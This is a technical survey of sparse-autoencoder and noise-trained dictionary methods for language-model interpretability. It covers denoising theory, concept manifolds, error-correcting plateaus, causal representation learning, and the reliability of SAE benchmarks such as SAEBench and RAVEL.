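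Noise also causes more error when two similar units are active together. Both units receive the same noise, so their errors are correlated if their encoder rows are similar, and the errors add up if their directions are similar too. Two active units with perpendicular directions, each passing noise of variance t², add 2t² to the error. If they have the same direction and encoder row, they add 4t². Bricken and colleagues conclude that units should specialize in different parts of the input. The exceptions are half-strength copies and pairs of units that are never active together.

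A unit cannot widen its margin by lengthening u, because t grows in proportion. It needs a direction along which the data are usually near zero and occasionally very large. For example, two directions can have the same variance, 0.99, where the data along the first are Gaussian and the data along the second are 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. Without noise, a feature for either direction can remove the whole error of 0.99. With s = 1, the best possible estimate along the Gaussian direction still leaves an error of about 0.50, while a ReLU unit with its threshold at 3 leaves about 0.02 along the sparse direction. Noise can therefore favour a sparse direction over a dense one with the same variance. This effect cannot appear in the linear calculation.

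### What happened on CIFAR-10

Bricken and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images. They trained autoencoders with 10,000 hidden units, either on the raw pixels (3,072 numbers per image) or on 256-number embeddings from a separate image network. On the embeddings, more noise led to fewer active units, and this varied little across three random seeds. The units' offsets converged to a common negative value and their encoder rows to a common length, so roughly the same number of units was active on every image. Giving all units the same offset made almost no difference.

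When an autoencoder was trained on raw pixels with noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, many units learned to respond to short edges or to small spots that contrast with their surroundings. Neurons in the visual cortex and the retina respond to similar patterns. An autoencoder trained with a sparsity penalty instead of noise also learned edge detectors, but no spot detectors. Noise can therefore produce different features from an ordinary sparsity penalty, even when both make the units sparse.

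The evidence for specialization is weaker. Noise-trained networks had less correlated errors in their hidden units. But by standard measures such as the cosine similarity between encoder rows, the noiseless network's random-looking weights were closer to perpendicular than the noise-trained networks' edge detectors. Bricken and colleagues say they found specialization hard to quantify, so this part of their claim rests on looking at pictures of the weights.

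Their experiments also test Arpit and colleagues' explanation. If sparsity came only from sampling, averaging over more noise samples should remove it. It did on the embeddings, where about half the units stayed active and the offsets hardly moved under plain gradient descent with either large batches or a low learning rate. But on raw pixels, the network became sparse even when each step used all 50,000 images at a low learning rate. Sampling thus seems to explain the sparsity on the embeddings, which are the easier data, but not on the pixels, where the sparse solution also had a lower loss.

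The paper also corrects Poole and colleagues' penalty for input noise. Their formula multiplied matrices of incompatible shapes and grew with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation instead of the square. Poole and colleagues confirmed the problem in correspondence. Their conclusion that input noise discourages overlap between active units still holds for the corrected penalty.

Bricken and colleagues also trained whole networks with noise. In small language models with three layers, they added noise before each layer's block of neurons for the first 200,000 training steps and then removed it. With noise of standard deviation 3, the share of active neurons at the end of training was 6%, 2% and 14% in the three layers, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise, and the models predicted text about as well as those trained without it. But in AlexNet, an image classifier, noise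 reduced accuracy on new images from 82% to between 54% and 65%, depending on the noise level.

The neurons in these networks are part of the computation, and the later layers learn along with them, whereas a dictionary learns from the fixed activations of a finished model. When the researchers injected noise only into the deeper layers of another network, the earlier layers learned to produce activations so large that the noise had little effect. Training a dictionary cannot change the model in this way. Sparse neurons in a network trained with noise are therefore no evidence that a noise-trained dictionary would find the variables of an ordinary network.

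### Does noise make features less polysemantic?

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that noise might remove polysemanticity, because it had produced different features from an ordinary sparsity penalty, but they did not measure its effect on polysemanticity. Edges and spots are easy to recognize in a picture of a unit's weights, while interpreting a language model's feature requires evidence about the many texts that activate it.

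Later work only partly supports this suggestion. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in a network's neurons can cause polysemanticity, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random initial weights sometimes assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SONI: Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection*, describes toy models in which the amount of noise added to the hidden layer controls the degree of superposition. Its method fine-tunes the model with targeted noise to make other features' directions perpendicular to a chosen one. The post does not apply the method to a language model or check its effect on steering. The two results are compatible because a network with little superposition can still have a neuron that represents two features.

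Some polysemanticity in dictionaries comes from the data. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives it from how often concepts occur together, even when they are statistically independent. For example, two independent concepts that are each present in half of all inputs appear together in a quarter of them. According to this theory, a dictionary that has to reconstruct well with few active features may mix the two concepts or split one between several features. Adding noise to the activations changes how much each error matters, but not how often the concepts occur together, so it does not remove this cause of polysemanticity.

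### Covering a curved manifold

In the cases so far, each feature had its own direction to represent. But many quantities in language models vary along a manifold, such as a curve or surface. Alain and Bengio point out that a nonlinear encoder, unlike a linear one, can use different directions at different points on a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studies how sparse autoencoders use this freedom.

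A dictionary's features can represent a manifold in several ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features reconstructs every point of the manifold, like coordinate axes. In *tiling*, each feature is active only on one region, and the regions together cover the manifold. The tiling is *shattered* if different regions use almost entirely separate features, and *diluted* if many features overlap but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, capture was best when about four features could be active at once, and worsened with fewer or more.

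Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the number of dimensions in the flat space that contains it, which they classify as dilution. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some features that were active for years with a particular final digit and others that were active for a particular decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which describes the same work, gives the example of temperature, with one feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

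None of these dictionaries was trained to test the effect of noise, but the effect on tiling can be estimated for a circle of radius 1. If a ReLU feature's encoder row has length 1 and points at some place on the circle, its match with a point at angle φ from there is cos φ. A feature that switches on above 0.8 covers 37 degrees on either side, so about five tiles fill the circle. At the centre of a tile, the match exceeds the threshold by a margin of 0.2, which is two standard deviations of the noise if s = 0.1. A narrower tile has a much smaller margin, because 1 − cos φ is roughly φ²/2, so keeping the margin at two standard deviations requires a tile width proportional to √s. With s = 0.01, about 16 tiles fit on the circle.

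This probably understates how strongly noise favours wide tiles. To output 1 at the centre of its tile, the encoder must multiply the excess of 0.2 by five, which also multiplies the noise by five. Four features that point both ways along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct the whole circle without this amplification, with at most two active at once. More noise should therefore push a ReLU dictionary away from fine tiling and towards capture.

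The calculation depends on the encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, while features that compete for a fixed number of places divide the space by angle. If only the best-matching feature is active, the border between two tiles is a line through the centre of the circle. Its distance from the middle of a tile is sin φ, which is close to φ for narrow tiles, so the tile width only has to grow in proportion to s. A margin of two standard deviations then allows about 16 tiles at s = 0.1 and 157 at s = 0.01. The same noise can thus permit much finer features with one encoder than with another, even for the same model and activations.

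Experiments on images give mixed results on whether noise makes features larger. Poole and colleagues found that more input noise produced features covering larger parts of handwritten digits. Bricken and colleagues report that, on natural images, more noise led to spot detectors, which cover less of the image than edge detectors. The size of a feature in an image is also not the same as the width of its tile on a manifold, so these experiments do not clearly show how noise affects tile width.

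Noise also leaves the position of the tiles undetermined. If the data are spread evenly around a circle and the noise is equally strong in every direction, rotating all the features together does not change the loss. Two training runs can then learn different but equally good features, which Bhalla and colleagues propose as one reason dictionaries differ between runs. The pressure against overlap does not prevent shattering either, because neighbouring tiles can have very similar directions without being penalised if they are never active together.

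Too much noise can erase distinctions that the model uses. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and its output probabilities changed smoothly. If the seven days were evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days would be about 0.87 apart. By the two-point rule from the previous section, noise with a standard deviation above about 0.43 would merge two neighbouring days into a single peak. Training a denoiser at that noise level would do little to keep the days separate, even though the model's outputs depend on which day it is.

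Noise can also favour a data artefact over a computational variable. In the animal-drawing network, a feature for an animal whose fifty attributes all equal 1 has a match of 7.1 on that animal and 3.5 on animals with half of those attributes at 1 and the rest at 0. If s = 0.5 and the threshold is halfway between these values, both are about 3.5 standard deviations from it. A feature for furriness has to separate 1 from 0, which leaves only one standard deviation on each side. The animal feature has the wider margin because it combines evidence from fifty coordinates, but the later layers compute with furriness. High variance, a wide margin and little overlap between active features depend only on the activations, the noise and the design of the dictionary, and not on the readout.

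## Can the distribution of activations show which variables the model uses?

The theorems on denoising do not fully connect the density of the data to the variables a network uses, because they do not determine a dictionary's features or involve the readout. A two-dimensional example can show each of these gaps exactly.

### Two dictionaries for one denoiser

Suppose one layer of a network represents four equally common objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The first number in the activation is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The data are the four points (±1, ±1). A researcher adds Gaussian noise of variance s² to each number.

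Colour and shape are independent here, and so is the noise on them, so the best estimate of each number depends only on its own noisy value. The formula for two data points therefore applies twice:

r*(x) = (tanh(x₁/s²), tanh(x₂/s²))

A dictionary can compute this with one feature per property. The directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the values are the two tanh terms. But a dictionary with one feature per object can compute it too. Let c₁ to c₄ be the corners, and give corner k the value

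zₖ = exp(cₖ·x/s²) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ·x/s²)

This is a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Here zₖ is the posterior probability of object k, so the weighted sum of the corners is again the posterior mean.

For example, when s = 1 and the noisy point is (0.5, 1), the property dictionary returns (0.462, 0.762). The object dictionary gives a weight of 0.644 to the red square, 0.237 to the blue square, 0.087 to the red circle and 0.032 to the blue circle. The weighted sum of their corners is also (0.462, 0.762).

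The two dictionaries give the same output at every point and noise level, so they have the same denoising loss, score and Jacobian. The later layers determine which one describes the network. The computational variables are the properties if one later circuit uses only colour and another uses only shape, but they are the objects if the later layers look up an unrelated fact about each of the four objects.

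In practice, the choice between object features and property features depends on the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary, not on the denoising loss. A sparsity penalty favours objects, as it favoured whole animals in the drawing network, because one object feature incurs a penalty of about 1.41λ and two property features incur 2λ. A limit on the number of features favours properties. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 property features cover every combination, but a dictionary of objects needs 100. Defenders of SAEs point out that a language model handles a huge number of unrelated tasks, so a dictionary can't hold a separate feature for every combination in each one. This pressure towards property features weakens as dictionaries grow, and it doesn't come from training with noise.

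Noise does matter if the features are ReLU units, because some features have larger margins than others. A colour feature has a match of +1 or −1, so a threshold at 0 leaves a margin of 1 on each side. A red-square feature has a match of 1.41 on red squares and 0 on the two objects that share one property with them, so the best threshold leaves a margin of 0.71. Noise therefore favours the properties here, although it favoured the animal in the animal-drawing network.

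The data determine whether noise favours features for single properties or for whole objects, and the later layers have no influence. Suppose there are n properties, each coded as ±1, and the most similar other object differs in k of them. A whole-object feature has a margin of k/√n, and a property feature has a margin of 1. With fifty properties, the whole-object feature has the wider margin if the object's nearest neighbour differs in at least eight of them. Noise therefore favours properties when the data combine them freely, and whole objects when most combinations never occur.

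### Two readouts for one set of activations

To illustrate the second gap, suppose the activation has two independent Gaussian coordinates, h₁ with variance 4 and h₂ with variance 0.25, and the network outputs h₂. A researcher trains a dictionary with a single linear feature, using noise of variance 1. By the calculation in the previous section, a feature for h₁ lowers the error by 3.2 and a feature for h₂ lowers it by 0.05, so training selects h₁.

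This dictionary explains about 90% of the variance in clean activations, but ablating its feature or steering along it doesn't change the output. Replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction makes the output constant, because the dictionary discards the only coordinate that affects the output.

Suppose a second network has the same activations but outputs h₁. Training with the same random seed gives exactly the same dictionary. Ablating the feature that was irrelevant in the first network now removes all the variation in the output.

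The same argument applies to any training method that uses only activations, a random seed and noise whose distribution does not depend on the readout. Changing the readout can change which variables the network uses but cannot change the dictionary, so no such method can be right for every network. This includes the training of ordinary SAEs and of dictionaries with noise on the activation or the input text. A larger dictionary would not solve the problem. With two features, it would represent both h₁ and h₂, but nothing in its training would indicate which one affects the output.

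The Gaussian example refutes the claim that the denoising theorems imply more faithful features for every network that meets their assumptions. Its density is smooth and positive everywhere, yet the best denoiser within the dictionary's limits still selects a variable that the first network doesn't use. Training without noise selects the same variable, so adding noise brings no improvement in this example.

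Noise much stronger along h₁ than along h₂ would reverse the ranking and make training select h₂. But to choose this noise, the researcher must already know that the readout ignores h₁. Objectives that compare the model's outputs reflect what the readout ignores, because computing them involves running the later layers.

There may not be a single set of variables for a dictionary to find, as the example of giraffes and size showed. According to an argument from the online debate about SAEs, this would complicate any map of the circuits. Suppose a thousand animals lie in a space of fifty attributes. If the map has a node for each animal, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants has few connections, but a circuit that reads size may need a thousand. If the nodes are attributes, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit needs fifty connections. Including both sets at half strength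 gives the correct sum, but every circuit then receives half its input through the wrong set.

Critics of this argument reply that if an elephant is nothing more than a bundle of attributes, the attributes are the network's real units. The counterargument is that some circuits respond to exactly that bundle, which a map of attributes alone would not show. The simplest description of the same activations may therefore differ between circuits. One proposed remedy is to break the network's weights into circuits first, then see which directions each circuit reads. It is not known how often circuits in real language models differ in this way.

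### Why trained networks may be different

The best reply to these examples is that nobody trained the networks in them. In a real network, the same training sets the layers before and after the activation. It favors a clear representation of a variable that helps predict the output, but not of one that no later layer reads. Language models also have to predict every kind of text, so many regularities in text are worth learning. On this view, most clusters that a dictionary finds in the activations are there because the network has formed a useful concept. One way to test this is to compare trained networks with randomly weighted ones.

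If the reply is right, density and use are correlated in trained networks, which would support the practical claim about noise. But the correlation may still be weak at a particular layer. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and a quantity can stay in this total long after the last layer that used it. Braun's team found an exception to the correlation in a trained model, a direction with high variance but almost no effect on the output.

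A related reply is that earlier computation leaves traces in the activations. A layer writes its results along particular directions, and its ReLU units leave bends and zeros in the distribution. A dictionary could use these traces to recover what the earlier layers computed.

Computing a variable can also make activations vary in ways that don't affect the result. Suppose ten ReLU neurons receive a number x, and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them, which approximates x². As x varies, the activation follows a bent path through ten dimensions, and a dictionary will probably describe segments of that path. But movement in the nine directions perpendicular to the weight vector has no effect on the sum. In a network this small, one can find the important direction from the output weights. It would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition.

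Features for segments of the path may still be useful to someone who only wants to monitor when the network computes x², because they are active on those inputs. But someone who wanted to predict the effect of changing one of these features would have to work out how it contributes to the weighted sum.

### Interference and wide margins

Superposition gives a more specific reason to expect noise to help. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study features that are either 0 or 1, and distinguish two senses in which an activation can represent them. In the weak sense, some flat boundary separates the activations where the feature is 1 from those where it is 0. In the strong sense, there is a vector u such that, on every input,

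|u·h − f| < ε

where f is the feature's value and ε is a small error.

The difference between strong and weak representations matters for later layers. If an activation strongly represents two features, two neurons can strongly represent their logical AND and OR. If the features are only weakly represented, the gap between 0 and 1 may be arbitrarily small compared with the spread on either side. Hänni and colleagues prove that there may then be no layer of neurons that makes even the AND separable. A variable therefore needs a wide margin for later layers to compute with it easily.

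In deep networks, interference from each layer would also add up, so the paper constructs layers that correct these errors. With them, a network of width d can compute logical circuits of width roughly d^1.5 and any depth polynomial in d, as long as few of the circuit's variables are active at once.

If trained networks do something similar, their later layers should remove noise by suppressing small disturbances that spread over many features, while still responding to a large change in one feature. A denoising objective that favours wide margins would then select for a property that the network's own variables need to have.

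Unused patterns can have this property too. The ANDs have strong representations in the random networks from the theorem mentioned earlier, which is in the same paper. The vector that reads each AND averages over all the neurons, so independent noise on the neurons changes the reading by an amount proportional to 1/√d. In a wide layer, noise would barely affect these readings, even though no later layer has learned to read the ANDs. A wide margin makes a variable easier to use, but it is not evidence that the network uses it.

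### Do language models correct small errors?

In several experiments, researchers have looked for error correction in language models by disturbing an activation and measuring the effect on later layers. Unlike the theorems on denoising, these experiments involve the readout.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations near the start of the language model GPT-2 small towards random directions, keeping their length fixed. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

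Training appears to create these regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found none in models with random weights, and saw the boundaries between regions sharpen during training. Prompts with different meanings tended to lie in different regions. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. They moved gradually from the activation for one text to the activation for another that differed only in its last token. For some pairs, the output stayed almost constant, switched abruptly, then stayed almost constant again. The switch became sharper with every layer between the activation and the output. These plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the blocks of neurons fixed. Holding fixed the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information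 between positions in the text, had little effect.

The plateaus do not prove that the model computes in superposition. A model that predicts text well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so we would expect some stability around real activations either way. We can also learn little about individual features from the plateaus unless the model responds differently to different directions.

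Early evidence on that point was weak. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real one than when they moved it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because of work with a better baseline. That work, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), found that SAE directions could affect the output more or less than the baseline, depending on the type of SAE and how sparse it was. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features and found that they lacked the plateaus of real ones. If the features were the model's own variables, and the researchers had combined them as the model does, the artificial activations should have had plateaus too.

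A more recent experiment compares directions with mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturbed activations near the start of Gemma-2-9B along two directions at once. They assume that the effect depends on

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. The exponent p measures whether the model treats the two directions as special. Suppose we choose units so that a disturbance of size 1 along either direction alone is just enough to leave the plateau. An equal mixture then needs a size of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). If p = 2, this is 1, and the mixture is no different from the pure directions. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions. With p = 2, the model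 could not single out more directions than the activation has dimensions, which superposition would require.

They measured p for pairs of directions from six sources. The last column below converts the mean exponent into the extra size that an equal mixture needs.

| Source of the directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra size for a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
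| Most active features of an SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| Search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | under 1% |
| Highest-variance directions | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | under 1% |

The SAE result is the most relevant to noise-trained dictionaries. That SAE was trained only on activations, yet the later layers respond slightly differently to its most active features than to random directions. The distribution of activations must therefore contain some information about which variables this model uses. Variance alone does not provide that information, because the later layers responded no differently to the directions of highest variance than to random ones.

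The effect is small, perhaps partly because the directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. They also found the matched-prompt result in five other language models, but tested SAE features only in Gemma.

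An exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched directly for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that the model might be returning activations to a curved manifold rather than correcting errors feature by feature. None of the dictionaries in these experiments was trained with noise, so the results do not show whether noise would raise the exponent.

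In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied the space between activations in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how far a small step moved the output a few layers later. They found a region around each real activation, which they call a basin, where the layers compress differences. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier where the layers stretch differences. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin.

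This comparison favors nonlinear denoisers over linear ones. The best linear denoiser depends only on the mean and covariance, which do not account for the barriers. A nonlinear denoiser can learn finer details of the density, some of which evidently affect the later layers.

Knowing where the basins are would still not tell us which dictionary is right. In the example of colours and shapes, each of the four corners could have a basin around it whether the later layers read colour and shape or look up the four objects.

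Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to steer Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength of each intervention so that the activation landed in the middle of the next basin. On web text, 6.6% of the model's most likely next tokens were non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the improvement was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%. They found the steering direction from texts labelled by language and the basins by running four of the model's layers, so the experiment supports using the readout to choose an intervention but does not test whether the density alone would have been enough.

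### What changes in the score can reveal

So far, the density has come from a single dataset. With several datasets that differ in a controlled way, the score can reveal individual variables. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove theorems of this kind in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*. Causal representation learning assumes that a few hidden variables, Z₁ to Z_n, influence one another and produce the observed data x = g(Z), where g is an unknown function. The aim is to recover the hidden variables and their causal relationships from x. According to the paper, earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general without additional supervision or enough variety in the data, even when the hidden variables are independent.

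Interventions provide the variety. Here an intervention changes the process that sets one hidden variable, and the researcher then collects a new sample of x. The method works because the score of the hidden variables is a sum with one term for each variable:

∇log p(z) = Σᵢ ∇log pᵢ(zᵢ | parents of zᵢ)

A variable's parents are the variables that directly influence it. Intervening on one variable changes only that variable's term, so the score changes only in the coordinates of that variable and its parents.

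A simple case shows how this removes an ambiguity that noise leaves in place. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let g rotate them by an unknown angle. The data form a round cloud whose score at x is −x for every angle, so the score doesn't identify the original axes. Now suppose an intervention raises the variance of Z₁ to 4. The score along Z₁ changes from −z₁ to −z₁/4, and the score along Z₂ stays the same. The difference between the two scores is ¾z₁ along the Z₁ axis and zero along the Z₂ axis, so it gives the direction of the Z₁ axis wherever z₁ is not zero.

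A researcher could estimate the two scores by training one denoiser on each sample, then subtract one denoiser's correction from the other's. An ordinary noise-trained dictionary learns from only one distribution, so it can't provide this difference.

The general method searches among encoders that allow perfect reconstruction for the one that makes the changes in the hidden score as sparse as possible. What it can recover depends on g and on the interventions:

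- If g is linear, one *hard* intervention on each hidden variable is enough. A hard intervention cuts the variable off from its parents and gives it a new random distribution. The method then recovers the variables up to their order and scale.
- If g is linear and the interventions are *soft*, so that a variable may still depend on its parents, the method in general recovers each variable only as a mixture with those that influence it, directly or indirectly.
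- If g is any smooth function with a smooth inverse, the theorem requires the original data and two different hard interventions on each variable. It recovers the variables up to their order and a smooth, invertible change of scale for each. The researcher does not need to know which variable each intervention affected.

All these results assume that the hidden variables have a positive, smooth density and that each intervention affects exactly one hidden variable. They also require at least as many observed numbers as hidden variables, a condition that a layer in superposition doesn't meet.

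Even where the conditions hold, the theorems recover variables of the process that generated the data. For a language model, these might include a text's topic or the language it is written in. The activations could encode all of these variables even if the later layers use only some of them. In the example with two readouts, suitable interventions on the process behind h₁ and h₂ would make both coordinates perfectly recoverable, whichever one the network outputs. Finding out which coordinate affects the output requires changing the activation itself and running the later layers on the result.

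## How can an experiment show that the model uses a feature?

To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activation and run the later layers on the result. Different kinds of change support different conclusions. Here, zⱼ is the value of feature j on some input, dⱼ is its direction, and F is the readout.

### Decoding, ablation, steering and swapping

The weakest test is to train a probe to predict a concept from the activation, without intervening on the network. A probe is a simple classifier that usually compares one weighted sum w·h with a threshold. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activation carries information about the concept. But the test doesn't involve F, so a probe could read h₁ perfectly in the earlier example, where the network outputs h₂ and ignores h₁.

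Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

h̃ = h − zⱼdⱼ

If F(h̃) differs from F(h), the output on that input depended on what the researcher removed, but the feature may still be a mixture of several variables, like "giraffe" in the drawing network. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the feature. Another component may carry the same information, or the change to h may be too small to leave the plateau where disturbances don't affect the output.

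Steering adds the direction, giving h + αdⱼ, often on inputs where the feature is inactive. It tests whether the later layers respond to the direction, but not whether the feature is active at the right times. With a large enough α, even a random direction changes the output.

A swap gives the feature the value z′ⱼ that it has on a second input:

h̃ = h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

The researcher states beforehand which parts of the output should change and which should stay the same. In the example of colours and shapes, suppose the researcher gives a red square the colour value of a blue circle. If separate circuits read colour and shape, the colour circuit should respond as it does to blue, and the shape circuit should respond as before. If the later layers look up an unrelated fact about each object, the swap replaces the whole fact, so no part of the output stays the same.

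A prediction is useful if a rival account of the network would get it wrong. Replacing the whole red square with the whole blue circle would not distinguish the two networks, because both would give the output for a blue circle.

Delisle and Tan ran a swap test of this kind on grammar. They copied the values of five features from one sentence into another whose subject differed in number, and predicted that the model would switch between "is" and "are". As a control, they copied the values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed. A set of features passed only if the model switched verbs in the first case and did not switch in the control.

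### Which benchmark scores involve the model's output?

Much of the published evidence about dictionaries comes from a standard set of tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. Two of them, both first used in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), ablate features.

In Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), the researcher trains a probe to recognise a profession on examples where profession and gender always go together, so the probe learns to rely on both. The researcher then zeroes the features most associated with gender. The score is the relative gain in the probe's accuracy on the profession.

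Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as different professions, with one probe for each. Let Δᵢⱼ be the accuracy that the probe for class j loses when the researcher ablates the features most relevant to class i. The score is

TPP = average of Δᵢᵢ − average of Δᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

If ablating the "nurse" features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 0.30 and each other probe's accuracy by 0.05, the nurse concept contributes the difference, 0.25, to the score. A high score means different concepts depend on different features.

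SCR and TPP don't use the model's own output. Karvonen and colleagues explain that both scores need only the SAE and stored activations, which avoids running the model. Two networks with the same activations but different readouts would therefore get identical scores. The scores can show that a small group of features isolates a concept, but not that the model uses those features.

Other parts of SAEBench do run the later layers. One is the loss recovered when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

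(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H is the model's prediction loss when the activation is replaced with the reconstruction (H*), replaced with zeros (H₀), or left unchanged (H_orig). This score tests the dictionary as a whole, so a good value does not show that any particular feature is one of the model's variables.

RAVEL comes closest to a swap test. The researcher gives the model a prompt about Paris and copies some feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The aim is for the model to answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. A *cause* score measures how often the intended answer changes, and an *isolation* score measures how often the other answers stay the same. The final score is their average. Leaving the activation unchanged gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so an intervention is useful only if its final score is above 0.5.

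RAVEL trains a mask to select which features to copy, so its score is for the best group of features that training could find. A high score is evidence that the dictionary allows precise edits, but it doesn't show whether each feature in the group is a variable the model computes with.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much these scores vary by chance. It ran each evaluation five times on one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed.

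| Measure | What produces the score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 features ablated | Probe | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | Probe | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| RAVEL, cause only | Model's answers | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | Model's answers | 0.706 | 0.004 |

The RAVEL average had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the cause score. If isolation varied independently of cause, the average would have a standard deviation of at least 0.0095. Isolation must therefore fall when cause rises, which suggests that different runs produce masks that balance the two differently. A noise-trained dictionary could look better on cause alone just because its mask has a lower isolation score.

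Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. When 50 or more features were ablated, TPP scores fell during training on every SAE he tested, as if training made the dictionaries worse. SCR scores with ten features fell on two of the four SAEs in one comparison. But in the 2024 paper, SCR scores at a later layer of the same model rose on average during training, reaching about 85% of their final value in the first tenth.

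Chanin also tested the measures on synthetic activations with 16,384 known directions. He compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect dictionary, which contained 4,096 of the true directions and their exact values. The perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the SAEs on SCR with ten features. When SCR ablated 500 features, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with ten features had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the SAEs' directions. RAVEL needs a real language model, so nobody can check it against known directions in this way.

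Sparsity also affects the scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that both TPP and RAVEL favoured dictionaries with more than 400 active features, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. This is another reason to hold sparsity fixed when comparing dictionaries trained with and without noise.

### Testing features against known variables

A small artificial network allows a more direct check, because the researcher knows its variables. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to compress 32 input variables into eight numbers and then restore them:

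h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each variable was zero 95% of the time, and some were more important to preserve than others. The network dropped ten and represented 22 well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on h. A good SAE had four active features at a time, and a deliberately degraded one had 13.

For each of the 22 variables, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, then presented the variable on its own in 500 inputs and ablated the matched feature. To measure how specific the effect was, Bal divided the drop in the variable's restored value by the average change in the other variables. The median ratio was about 169 for the good SAE and exactly zero for the degraded one.

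In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were causally inert. They were never active when their variable was present, so ablating them removed nothing. In the good SAE, two of the 22 were inert. Most of the 17 had not matched their variable closely, which makes their inertness less surprising. Bal names only one with a cosine similarity above 0.90, the usual threshold for a successful match. The two in the good SAE are more worrying because their similarities exceeded 0.999.

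The rates also depend on the training run. Bal retrained both SAEs with settings that made the calculation exactly repeatable. In the degraded SAE, 18 of the 22 variables now had a match above 0.90, and three of those 18 matches were inert. The good SAE again matched all 22 variables, and two of those matches were inert.

Both inert matches in the good SAE have the same cause. The toy network stored some variables in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did. Variables 1 and 8 were one such pair. The SAE had a feature that pointed towards variable 1 and was active whenever that variable was present. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine, so it also assigned this feature to variable 8. But a ReLU encoder passes only positive values, so the feature stayed off when variable 8 appeared.

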